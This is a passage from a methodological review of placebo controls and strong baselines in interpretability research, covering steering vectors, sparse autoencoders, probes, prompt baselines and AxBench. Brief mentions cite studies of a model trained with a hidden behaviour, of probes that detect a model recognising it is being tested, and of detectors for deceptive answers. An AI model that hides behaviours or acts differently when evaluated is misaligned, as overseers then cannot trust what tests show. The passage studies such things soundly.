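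Raj tested learned vectors against all three kinds of placebo on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. Each question had two answers, and the score was the probability the model assigned to the answer showing the behaviour. Raj fixed the layers and strengths before running any placebo, which left 109 settings, and drew 20 placebo vectors of each kind at every setting. On new questions, the learned vectors moved the probability by an average of 0.124 in the intended direction, while the average placebo had almost no effect. The learned vectors' gain was nearly the same, 0.125, on the questions used to choose the settings.

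| Vector | Average gain, lowest and highest of the four models | Settings where the learned vector exceeded the placebos' 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 0.081 to 0.168 | |
| Random, equal length | −0.001 to 0.004 | 105 of 109 |
| Random, equal KL divergence | 0.000 to 0.014 | 92 of 109 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.011 to 0.009 | 79 of 109 |

These averages are good evidence that disturbing the models did not by itself produce the behaviours, but weaker evidence that each placebo was inert. A random or shuffled vector is as likely to come up as its opposite. If one raises sycophancy by 10 points and the other lowers it by 10, the average change is zero even though neither vector is inert.

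The counts in the last column don't have this problem. In 30 of the 109 settings, at least one of the 20 shuffled-label vectors did as well as the learned one. Random vectors of equal length did so in only 4. These counts are rough because each setting had only 20 placebos, and Raj treats them as descriptive, but they suggest that some shuffled vectors had a real effect on the behaviour.

### Random vectors with effects of their own

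Random vectors can fail as placebos because the disturbance itself changes the outcome. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the activations of OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model, to predict whether the next event in a story would change the relations between characters. They then steered the model along the probe's direction and measured the share of such events in the new stories.

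The placebo was a single random vector of equal length, at right angles to the probe's direction. Each condition had 100 stories at each of six strengths. At the two highest strengths, the random vector lowered the share of social events by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points compared with no steering, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. At the four lower strengths, it changed the share by about 3 points or less.

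The choice of control therefore changes the apparent size of the steering effect:

| Steering | Change from no steering | Change from random vector |
|---|---|---|
| Towards social events, second-highest strength | +17.1 points | +23.7 points |
| Away from social events, second-highest strength | −24.4 points | −17.8 points |
| Towards social events, highest strength | +26.1 points | +33.9 points |
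| Away from social events, highest strength | −32.7 points | −24.9 points |

The vector looks better at removing social events than at adding them when compared with no steering, but better at adding them when compared with the random vector. As in the skin-cream trials, a study needs both comparisons. The comparison with no steering measures the total change that a user would see, and the comparison with the random vector measures what the probe's direction contributes.

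Jung and colleagues acknowledge that one random vector is a limited control. Any strong push may make this model write fewer social events, or this particular vector may happen to have that effect. Telling these explanations apart would require testing more random vectors.

In *STEERCHECK*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) used 320 random vectors as controls when steering the open-weight model Qwen3-14B to be less sycophantic, and matched every vector on KL divergence. The random vectors averaged 26.5% of the learned vector's effect. Effects that depend on direction should largely cancel out over so many random vectors, so most of this must come from disturbing the model at all. A team that compared the learned vector only with the untreated model would have attributed its whole effect to its direction.

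### Shuffled vectors that keep the ingredient

A placebo can also fail in the opposite way, by retaining some of the ingredient. For steering vectors, researchers can measure how much with the *cosine* of the angle between the placebo and the learned vector:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they are opposite.

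Isotropic vectors almost always have cosines close to zero with any chosen direction. To see why, take a random vector of length 1 in $d$ dimensions and turn the coordinate axes so that the learned vector lies along the first one. The cosine is then just the random vector's first coordinate. The squares of all $d$ coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so the average square of each is $1/d$. Positive and negative values are equally likely, which makes the average cosine zero and its standard deviation

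$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The cosine between a random vector and a fixed direction in d dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√d. In two dimensions this is 0.71, so a random vector often points roughly the right way. The residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, which gives 1/64, or about 0.016, so a cosine of 0.5 would be 32 standard deviations from zero. Luo and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.014 for their random vectors, which matches the rule for about 5,000 dimensions.

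Shuffling the labels does not have this effect. Suppose a team has 100 pairs of examples, and the difference within each pair has 3 units along a shared sycophancy direction and 4 units in a perpendicular direction that varies from pair to pair, giving it a length of 5. When the team averages the differences with the correct labels, the shared 3 units remain, while the varying parts mostly cancel and shrink to about $4/\sqrt{100} = 0.4$. The resulting vector points almost exactly along the sycophancy direction.

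With random signs, the shared part mostly cancels too, shrinking to a typical size of $3/\sqrt{100} = 0.3$, while the whole vector shrinks to about $5/\sqrt{100} = 0.5$. But the researcher then scales the placebo up to match the learned vector, which undoes the shrinkage. The typical cosine is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, positive or negative. Using 10,000 pairs would not help, because both numbers would shrink by the same factor.

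Luo and colleagues derive the general version. If $d_i$ is the difference for pair $i$ and $u$ is the learned direction scaled to length 1, the standard deviation of the placebo's cosine is approximately

$$A = \frac{\sqrt{\text{average of }(d_i\cdot u)^2}}{\sqrt{\text{average of }\|d_i\|^2}}$$

For the Qwen vector, $A$ was 0.606 and the measured standard deviation was 0.577. Of the 320 shuffled vectors, 25.3% had a cosine of at least 0.5 with the learned vector. Simulations showed the same problem in 21 combinations of model, layer and behaviour, all from the Qwen family, with a standard deviation of at least 0.44 in each.

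In their main experiment, Luo and colleagues compared the learned vector with three families of 320 placebo vectors each: random vectors, shuffled vectors, and random directions within the eight dimensions along which the model's activations vary most. They measured how much each vector changed the strength of the model's preference for one of two answers over the other. The learned vector scored 4.23.

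| Placebo family | Cosine of 0.5 or more | 95th percentile of effect | Placebos that beat the learned vector | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0% | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 |
| Random within eight main dimensions | 7.8% | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 |
| Shuffled labels | 25.3% | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 |

Luo and colleagues had set the threshold at 0.01 in advance, so the learned vector beat the first two families but not the shuffled vectors. All four shuffled vectors that beat it were near copies of it, with cosines between 0.80 and 0.93. If only two had beaten it, the learned vector would have passed.

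The failure is a poor reason to think that the labels did nothing. The p-value itself is sound if the labels within each pair were interchangeable under the hypothesis being tested. If they carried no information, the real labelling would be just one more sequence of coin tosses, and it would rarely land among the top 1%. But the test has trouble detecting a real effect when so many of the placebos contain a good dose of the drug. (The threshold was also strict. At the more usual 0.05, the learned vector would have passed against all three families.)

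A modest dose turned out to be enough. Luo and colleagues pooled all 960 placebos and grouped them by cosine:

| Average cosine with the learned vector | Average effect, as a share of the learned vector's |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| −0.49 | −17% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

Vectors with a cosine of 0.30 to the learned direction had nearly three quarters of its full effect. Beating isotropic vectors therefore shows only that the learned direction is better than directions unrelated to it, and many other directions would pass the same test. Luo and colleagues did this analysis after seeing the results, for one behaviour at one layer of one model, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

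The learned vector also failed a stricter test against all three families. Luo and colleagues required it to help even on the questions where it worked worst, which they measured by the seventh-lowest of 128 individual effects. That effect was −1.5, so the vector pushed the wrong way on some questions. They don't know how often a good vector would fail this test.

However, two vectors did pass the full set of tests. Luo and colleagues built them as a positive control, like sertraline in the St John's wort trial, to make two models continue English text in French. When shuffling in this later experiment, they gave a plus sign to exactly eight pairs in each block of 16 and a minus sign to the other eight, instead of tossing a coin for every pair. In the example with 100 pairs, balanced signs would cancel the shared 3 units completely. Real pairs vary, so some alignment may remain, and Luo and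 colleagues warn that their measurements for coin tosses don't carry over to the balanced version.

They recommend that anyone who uses shuffled labels publish $A$ and the spread of the cosines. Both take one line of algebra on activations the team has already stored. A team should also draw enough placebos, because with $B$ of them the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$. Luo and colleagues' first attempt used 100 vectors in each of three families, so it could not have reached their own threshold.

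### When the direction works for another reason

A learned vector can beat every placebo and still not do what its name suggests. The comparison shows that the vector's direction matters, but the researcher still has to find out why.

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built steering vectors from multiple-choice questions about social norms in which A stood for "taboo", B for "normal" and C for "expected". A vector that pushes the model from A towards C may make it judge behaviour as expected or just make it say "C". To tell which, the researchers kept the vector fixed and reassigned the letters, for instance so that A meant "expected". They also subtracted the average effect of random vectors of equal length.

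Steering mostly affected the model's preference for a letter rather than for the meaning assigned to it. With the original assignment of letters to answers, steering shifted the preference for the target answer by 4.63 on the researchers' scale. Under the five other assignments, it shifted the preference towards the old letter by 3.00 to 4.13 and towards the intended meaning by −0.97 to 2.18. The result depends on the task: on a dataset of everyday moral judgments, steering affected the preference for the meaning more than for the letter. A team that wants to claim that a vector controls meaning should therefore test it with the letters rearranged.

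Luo and colleagues found that vectors against sycophancy can also be confused with vectors for contrariness, because a model that contradicts users will look less sycophantic on any test in which the user is always wrong. They wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right, and scored two models in two ways. Steering improved the score for all four combinations of model and scoring method when the user was wrong, but lowered it for three of them when the user was right, as a vector for contrariness would.

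### Placebos for probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe with enough capacity may learn a task from its training examples even if the activations contain little organised information about it. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks*, in which the researcher assigns each word an arbitrary label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The probe can succeed only by memorising the label for each word. A probe is informative to the extent that it does better on the real task than on the control task.

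For a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the claimed ingredient is the dictionary of features it learns. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, removed that ingredient in three ways:

- In the *Frozen Decoder*, every feature has a random direction that never changes. The network learns only when to activate each feature.
- In the *Frozen Encoder*, the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature are random and fixed. The network learns the features' directions and activation thresholds.
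- In the *Soft-Frozen Decoder*, the directions start at random and may move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

The researchers included the Soft-Frozen Decoder because they had noticed that SAEs learn very little about feature directions early on. After 5% of training, one SAE already explained 80% of the variation in the activations, close to its final 86%, but most of its feature directions had barely moved.

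They trained the placebos and ordinary SAEs on the same 500 million tokens and compared them on standard measures. To measure interpretability, they had one language model describe a feature from the texts that activate it most, and another use the description to predict which of 100 other texts activate it. *Sparse probing* measures how well a single feature identifies a concept such as positive sentiment. *Causal editing* measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as moving Paris from France to Japan, without changing other facts.

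The placebos did remarkably well. The best of them scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for the trained SAE, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. But these are the best scores on each measure, and they don't all belong to the same placebo. The separate figures for the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B are less even:

| Measure | Trained SAE | Frozen Decoder | Frozen Encoder | Soft-Frozen Decoder |
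|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

The Soft-Frozen Decoder produced the tie in causal editing, and it is the least inert of the three. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that a given true feature falls within the permitted range of any of the 73,728 random starting directions is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵. That is correct, but a direction can be useful without matching a feature exactly. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction and still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that starting direction. Luo and colleagues' steering vectors had most of their effect at cosines below 0.6, though in a different model and on a different task.

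This objection doesn't fully explain the scores. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which lowers the attainable cosine from 0.6 to about 0.3, the Soft-Frozen Decoder still scored 0.68 on causal editing and 0.64 on sparse probing. The Frozen Decoder, whose directions are fixed, came within 0.03 of the trained SAE on sparse probing. Among tens of thousands of features, one will probably track a given concept fairly well by chance.

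Across two models and three layers, trained SAEs still did significantly better than the placebos in all 30 comparisons of variation explained, 21 of 30 in sparse probing and 20 of 30 in causal editing. The remaining comparisons do not show that the two perform equally well, because each rests on only three training runs.

A tie may also mean that the measure is poor. One Frozen Decoder trained on Llama-3-8B collapsed, explaining none of the variation and doing no better than chance on sparse probing, yet it scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. Because a broken SAE came so close, a near-tie on causal editing in that model is almost uninformative. In drug-trial terms, the measure has little assay sensitivity there.

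Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, reaches a similar conclusion about SAEBench, the usual suite of SAE tests. Chanin found that two of its measures, neither used in the comparisons above, should not be used at all, and that the others vary too much across repeated tests of the same SAE. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs.

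The results of their synthetic test are harder to blame on the benchmarks, because the correct features were known. They built artificial activations with 100 dimensions from 3,200 invented features, about 20 of them active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active features. Some features were common and many were rare, as in real models. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

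TopK also did far better in an easier version where all 3,200 features were equally common. It recovered 99.9% of them, while another design, BatchTopK, found 3. So SAEs can find the true features under favourable conditions, but a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that they have. On real activations, TopK lost its advantage, and its frozen versions remained competitive.

Other researchers have used a placebo model instead of a placebo SAE. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* describes SAEs trained on the activations of language models with random weights. These models had learned nothing, yet in many settings their SAEs received interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs for trained models.

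Several interpretability researchers accepted that result but attributed it partly to the automated labelling, according to a commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. The commenter added that the three sample features shown for the random models each responded to a single token. An automated judge can easily describe and predict such a feature, so high scores need not imply interesting features. This defence applies less well to the frozen SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues, some of whose features responded to broader ideas such as future events and deadlines.

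Random dictionaries also help judge whether SAEs learn the same features in each training run. Features from two runs will be somewhat similar by chance, because each feature has thousands of possible matches. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* therefore compares every stability score with the score for random dictionaries. In runs with limited computing power, the similarity between features stayed within 1.5% of the random level even when reconstruction seemed to have stopped improving.

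### Placebos for prompts and fine-tuning

Prompts are harder to match than vectors, because removing information from a text also changes its length and wording. In *Form, Not Content?*, İşcan (2026) tried to match prompts for code repair. When a small language model writes a faulty program, developers often show it the error and ask it to try again. If the second program works, the error message may have helped, or the model may have benefited only from another attempt and a more structured prompt.

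İşcan took 40 programming tasks that models with about 1.5 billion parameters had failed to solve and gave each arm four attempts per task. A task counted as solved if at least one attempt passed the public tests. In the treatment arm, a learned system chose information about the model's errors and put it in the prompt. The placebo prompt kept the task, the layout and the instructions but replaced the error information with uninformative text of the same shape. A second placebo used plausible error information from a different task.

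The model solved 10 tasks with the real error information and 12 with the empty version.

The fine-tuning experiment used the same 40 tasks. İşcan trained one low-rank adapter on 1,964 examples that matched tasks and failed programs with their actual errors. İşcan trained the placebo adapter on the same error descriptions, reassigned to the wrong tasks. Both adapters had the same number of examples and training settings. The model solved 8 tasks with the real adapter, 10 with the placebo adapter and 8 with no adapter.

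Before running the experiments, İşcan fixed a rule with two requirements. In the prompt experiment, the system given real error information had to solve at least three more tasks than a version that did not learn during the run, and at least five more than with each placebo. If it had met only the first requirement, İşcan would have credited the form of the prompt and not its content. The results did not support the claim that the error content helped.

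The results also don't show that the real information was useless. With 40 tasks, a difference of two could easily be due to chance, and İşcan did not test for equivalence. The statistical test counts only the tasks that one arm solved and the other did not. Even if the arm with real information had solved every task that the placebo arm solved, it would have needed to solve six more to meet the strictest of the corrected thresholds. İşcan did not match the prompts' exact length or vocabulary, and the results cover only very small models, which may be worse than large ones at using an error report.

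This kind of control is easy to get wrong. İşcan's first placebo left out the error information, but it also replaced the programming task with a generic request and a made-up function name. Almost any sensible prompt would have outperformed it, and the result would have looked like proof that error information works. İşcan noticed the fault in a pilot run and put the task back.

An earlier result in the same project needed a different kind of matching, on the number of attempts. A system that chose which experimental condition got each attempt at a task seemed to raise the success rate by 6 percentage points, but the gain vanished when İşcan compared the system with allocating the same number of attempts at random.

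## How to choose and tune a strong simple baseline

Unlike an inert control, which leaves out the part that is supposed to work, a simple baseline should work as well as modest effort allows. Researchers are tempted to stop improving it early because it usually competes with their own technique. For example, a team may spend months adjusting its steering vector and ten minutes writing the prompt it compares the vector with.

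A sensible team picks the baseline before seeing any test results. It then decides how much data, access, tuning and compute each arm gets, and tunes both arms on questions it won't use in the final comparison.

### What a competent person would try in an afternoon

To pick a baseline for each task, the team can ask what a competent person who had never heard of the new technique would try in an afternoon.

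| Task | Baselines to try |
|---|---|
| Change a model's behaviour | An instruction, with or without worked examples; fine-tuning a small low-rank adapter |
| Detect a property of an answer | Answer length or word counts; a linear probe; a direct question to a language model |
| Find out how two models differ | A language model that reads both models' answers and lists the differences |

Most of these are cheap enough to try together. (AXBENCH, the steering benchmark by Wu and colleagues, includes a prompt, and the "quiver of arrows" test for detectors asks whether a new method adds anything to a whole set of older ones.)

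The simplest baselines are the easiest to forget. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) re-evaluates methods for detecting hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers. Some of these methods generate ten answers to each question and measure how much they vary. Simple rules based on answer length often did as well or better. Part of the problem was that earlier researchers had labelled answers as true or false with ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer, which is sensitive to length. When a language model judged the answers instead, the AUROC of one detector fell from 0.85 to 0.58 on one dataset. Testing a length rule early on would have given researchers reason to suspect the labels.

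Language models can now do much of the afternoon's work themselves. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, took 36 prediction tasks from papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals, each of which had introduced a deep-learning method. They asked Claude Opus 5 to write a baseline for each task, with no pretrained weights, no graphics processor and a 30-minute limit on running time. They scored it by the share of the published method's gain that it recovered:

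$$\text{strength} = \frac{M_{\text{baseline}} - M_{\text{trivial}}}{M_{\text{published}} - M_{\text{trivial}}}$$

Each $M$ is a score on the task, and the trivial predictor uses a rule such as always guessing the most common category. If the trivial predictor gets 60% right, the published method gets 90% and the baseline gets 87%, the baseline's strength is 0.9.

The median strength was 95.5%, and on 12 of the 36 tasks the typical baseline matched or beat the published method. On six tasks it recovered less than half of the gain, so some of the elaborate methods clearly achieved something the baselines could not. "Simple" was a loose term, since the model could train neural networks and sometimes did. The task documentation also often included the score to beat, which a person working blind would not have known.

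### What each arm should get

Giving the technique and the baseline the same resources makes it easier to attribute a difference in their results to the methods. But a comparison at equal resources hides the advantage of a method that needs few. The best compromise differs for data, access, tuning and computing.

**Labelled data.** *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) gives every steering method the same pairs of good and bad examples, so that none has the advantage of better examples. An instruction needs no examples, but a team that has 500 labelled pairs for its steering vector should let the baseline use them too. The team can use them to test different wordings, paste a few into the prompt, or fine-tune an adapter. If users will have only 20 pairs, though, the best method with 500 may not be the best for them. On nine tasks, Ellington and colleagues found that the baselines' median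 strength was 0.82 with all the training data, 0.80 with half and 0.62 with a tenth. The drops were not statistically significant with so few tasks, but they are a reason to compare methods at more than one amount of data.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) compared two ways of finding unexpected differences between models. In the simple method, a language model describes how two models' answers differ, and software groups similar descriptions. The other method runs the answers through a separate model with a sparse autoencoder and looks for features that are active more often for one model than for the other. Both methods needed only the text of the answers, so they could be compared on the same input, and both suit outside testers who cannot see a company's weights. The two methods did about equally well on new prompts, and the simple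 method described the differences in more general terms.

But both missed the hidden behaviour of one model, which researchers had trained to assume that its user was female. The assumption never appeared in the model's answers, and Kempf and colleagues think access to its internals might have revealed it. Giving every arm the same access can therefore remove the one advantage an elaborate method has. A team with access to the weights should run the comparison twice, once with every arm limited to text and once with each arm using whatever it can.

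**Tuning effort.** The best evidence on tuning comes from research on *optimizers*, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training. Papers on new optimizers often report that theirs is 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard one. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuned AdamW and ten alternatives with equal care. Several earlier papers had used the same AdamW recipe, and changing only its learning rate (the size of each training step) made training up to twice as fast. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and the speedup fell to about 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters.

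Giving every method the same settings does not ensure a fair comparison, because different methods work best with different settings. Wen and colleagues found that the optimizer Lion worked best with a weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) of about 0.6, while AdamW worked best with about 0.1. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) points out that copying AdamW's settings to a new optimizer can be unfair to the new one. Steering vectors may likewise need different layers and strengths.

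Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, found that over 90% of one method's reported advantage came from a shared setting that suited the baseline badly. The method reduces weight decay during training with the Muon optimizer. At the shared setting, it beat constant weight decay by 0.035 bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which was equivalent to a 1.52-fold saving in compute. After Xin tuned both methods, the gap fell to 0.0026 bits per byte and the saving to 1.03-fold.

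Equal effort is hard to define when one method takes seconds to try and another takes hours. Testing fourteen wordings of a prompt may take less time than making one new steering vector. Users also benefit from a method that works the first time, but a comparison made after heavy tuning doesn't show which methods do. Plotting each method's score against the hours spent on it would show how well it works both at first and after tuning.

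A linear probe takes little compute, whereas questioning a second model directly means running that model on every conversation. A company that monitors millions of conversations should compare the two methods at equal compute, perhaps by letting the second model read only a sample. For a rare and important check, such as a test before release, the more accurate method is probably worth the extra compute. The unit used to measure compute also matters. *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that some optimizers add hours of running time that the usual count of arithmetic operations doesn't include.

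### Choosing settings on separate data

Part of the best setting's score is luck, sometimes a large part. Suppose a team tries a steering vector at two strengths in each of seven layers, and all 14 settings have the same true success rate of 70%. If the team tests each setting on 230 questions, each score has a standard error of about 3 points. The 14 scores will scatter around 70%, and the team will pick the highest.

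If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of $n$ scores exceeds the true value on average by

$$3\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,n\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz$$

Here $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. For $n = 14$ the integral is 1.70, so the excess is 5.1 points, and the team would typically report about 75%. The excess is 1.7 points for two settings, 3.5 for five and 6.7 for fifty. The excess is smaller if every setting is tested on the same questions, because the scores then share some of their random error.

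If the technique got 14 settings and the baseline got only one, the technique would look about 5 points better even if it were no better. Giving the baseline 14 settings too would make the errors in the two scores cancel on average when the scores are compared, but both published scores would still be too high.

To fix this, the team divides the data into three parts. It builds the vector or probe on the first, chooses the settings on the second, and scores the chosen version once on the third. A setting that did well on the second part only by chance has no advantage on the third. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) compares ten probes that detect whether a model recognises a test, and uses held-out samples to choose the layer for each.

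Tuning is still worthwhile when settings really differ. Suppose the true quality of the 14 settings also varies, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest score will then be about 7.2 points above the settings' average true quality, and half of that difference, 3.6 points, will be real improvement. A team that tries only one wording of its baseline prompt misses that 3.6-point improvement on average.

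### How a baseline ends up weak

With language models, the most common worry is that the baseline is a single untuned prompt, but a baseline can also lack an option that the new technique has. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes favourable results for SAE classifiers against baselines that read only the last token's activations. In another study, SAE probes that combined information from all tokens lost part of their apparent advantage once researchers let the baseline combine tokens too.

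Baseline scores copied from an older paper are hard to compare with new results because they depend on that paper's prompt, test questions and judge. Settings do not always transfer either. Xin predicted the best weight decay for a larger model from two smaller ones, and the prediction was too high. Using it would have raised the baseline's loss by 0.0014 bits per byte. The true gap between the tuned methods at that size was 0.0051, so using the predicted setting for the baseline alone would have made the new method's lead look more than a quarter larger.

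Testing on an old model can also weaken a prompting baseline, because prompting depends on how well the model follows instructions. A technique may beat prompting on an old model and lose to it on a new one. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, examined 18,574 papers that test language models, mostly in applied fields such as medicine and law. The median paper's models trailed the best one available at the time of testing by 10.45 points on an index of general capability, more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the testing date for most papers; among the 746 that gave a date and used a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who steer models often can't use the strongest ones, because steering requires open weights and the strongest models are closed, but they can still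 test the newest open model they can run.

Choosing test cases because the baseline fails on them biases the comparison against it. Suppose a simple detector and a new one each catch 80% of deceptive answers, and their misses are unrelated. A team runs the simple detector on 1,000 deceptive answers and keeps the 200 it missed as "hard cases". The simple detector caught none of these, while the new one will catch about 160. If the team had kept the new detector's misses instead, the result would have been reversed. Hard cases are useful, but the team should define them by something other than either detector's errors, such as their topic.

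### How often weak baselines mislead

The most careful count comes from physics, where *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed research on solving the equations that describe fluids. Standard numerical methods divide space and time into small steps, and larger steps make them faster but less accurate. Many researchers had compared the speed of a neural network that gave rough answers with that of a very accurate standard method.

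McGreivy and Hakim set two rules for a fair comparison. The methods must have equal accuracy or equal running time, and the standard method must be efficient for the equation being solved. These rules serve the same purpose as the requirements for dose and patients in E10. Of the 82 articles McGreivy and Hakim found, 76 reported that machine learning outperformed the standard method.

| Baseline in the 76 articles | Number | Share |
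|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60 | 79% |
| Possibly weak | 2 | 3% |
| Apparently fair | 14 | 18% |

They then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and in seven of them the standard method won. One speedup shrank from 1,000 times to 7 times. In another article, the neural network went from 12 times faster than the baseline to at least 35 times slower. The ten comparisons came mostly from highly cited articles on simpler equations, not a random sample, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field.

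Selective reporting made the results look even better. Of the 76 articles with favourable results, 61 mentioned speed or computing requirements in the abstract. McGreivy and Hakim also sampled 60 articles about a type of neural network that specialists know to be slower than standard methods, and only 5 of the abstracts mentioned this disadvantage.

The search ended in April 2023, and fluid dynamics has its own problems, such as machine-learning researchers not knowing which numerical methods are fast. Audits of safety and interpretability research are less thorough. For *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer 20 questions about each of 617 papers on explaining machine-learning models, all from three leading conferences. It classified 77% as proposing a new method and about 74% as comparing their work with existing explanation methods. The researchers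 checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88%. The comparison question did not cover simple baselines from outside the field, so a paper could be among the 74% without comparing its method with a prompt or a word count.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers for independent verification, such as a replication or an outside audit of the main claim, and found none. With only ten papers checked, the true share of alignment papers with such verification could be as high as 28%, and Navaie did not examine baselines. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) says that many interpretability papers lack rigorous comparisons with alternative approaches, but gives no count. None of these audits gives a figure for alignment research comparable to the 79%. The evidence that alignment research has the same problem comes from individual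 re-tests, like those of the hallucination detectors.

### Whether strong baselines kill young methods

A new technique is usually compared with one that has had years of improvement. Prompting benefits from developers' work training models to follow instructions, while a steering method may be the work of two people over a summer. If reviewers reject every technique that performs worse than a tuned prompt, researchers may drop ideas that would have outperformed it after a few more years of work.

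Some methods have improved in this way. In Wen and colleagues' careful comparison, Muon still had an advantage of roughly 10% over AdamW for models with 1.2 billion parameters. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) describes a variant whose advantage in the same setting is 20–30% and grows with longer training. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) presents a steering method that compares well with prompting on AXBENCH, where earlier steering methods often lost to prompting, although prompting is still better with more complex instructions.

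These examples are a good argument against abandoning a method after one defeat, but a poor argument for testing it against a weak baseline. Xin repeated the weight-decay comparison on models of three sizes:

| Parameters active for each token | Gap at the shared setting | Gap after tuning both methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 million | 0.0350 | 0.0036 |
| 3.9 million | 0.0311 | 0.0040 |
| 15 million | 0.0241 | 0.0051 |

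At the shared setting, the new method's advantage shrinks as models grow, which would be a reason to give up on it. After tuning, the advantage is much smaller but grows with model size, which hints that the method might be worth pursuing. (The tuned gap for the smallest model is slightly larger here than the 0.0026 above because Xin tuned fewer settings in this comparison.) The trend is tentative because the models are tiny and Xin had only one run per setting at the two larger sizes.

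To the related argument that deep learning also advanced through improvised methods long before anyone had a theory of them, Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that those methods had measurable uses and rising benchmark scores, whereas research on explanations lacks a clear signal of progress. Patience with a young method is easier to justify if the gap between it and a strong baseline is shrinking, which researchers can know only by measuring it.

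To protect new methods without hiding their weaknesses, McGreivy and Hakim propose that journals should not reject a paper because its method lost to a baseline, but may reject it for making the comparison badly. Reviewers who prefer winning methods may be slow to follow this rule, so McGreivy and Hakim also recommend *registered reports*, in which a journal reviews the planned experiments and, before anyone knows which method wins, promises to publish the results.

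## Steering a model: prompting against steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, compares twelve ways of getting a concept into a model's answers and twelve ways of detecting a concept in a text. Prompting won the steering test by a wide margin, and sparse autoencoders did badly at both tasks. Several teams have since responded with better steering methods, and a few match or beat prompting on AxBench's own score. But these methods usually damage the rest of the answer more than prompting does, and prompting is still far ahead on precise instructions.

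### How AxBench works

A concept in AxBench is a short description, such as "References to rental services and associated equipment". Wu and colleagues took the descriptions from public labels that language models had written for the features of existing SAEs. They drew 500 for each of four places in two open models from Google, namely layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. (The names give the approximate number of parameters, in billions.)

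Each concept has 144 training examples. In the positive half, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, answers an instruction and works the concept in. The negative half consists of the Gemma model's own ordinary answers to other instructions. The two halves therefore differ in author as well as in concept, so a difference-in-means vector may partly encode the difference between GPT-4o-mini's prose and Gemma's.

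For the prompting arm, GPT-4o-mini receives the concept's description and writes a prompt that tells Gemma to include the concept in its answers, even where it seems out of place. The prompt may include examples. Wu and colleagues put it before the user's instruction and score the result. They do not compare wordings or otherwise tune the prompt.

The steering methods get more tuning. For each concept, Wu and colleagues take ten everyday instructions and have the steered model answer them at 14 steering strengths. They use five of the instructions to pick the best strength for that concept and method, and the other five to score the method at that strength. Five answers are too few to choose reliably among 14 strengths, so a method will sometimes get a poor one. To save computing, the team also tunes the training settings of several steering methods for detection rather than steering. Both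 choices probably lower the steering scores somewhat.

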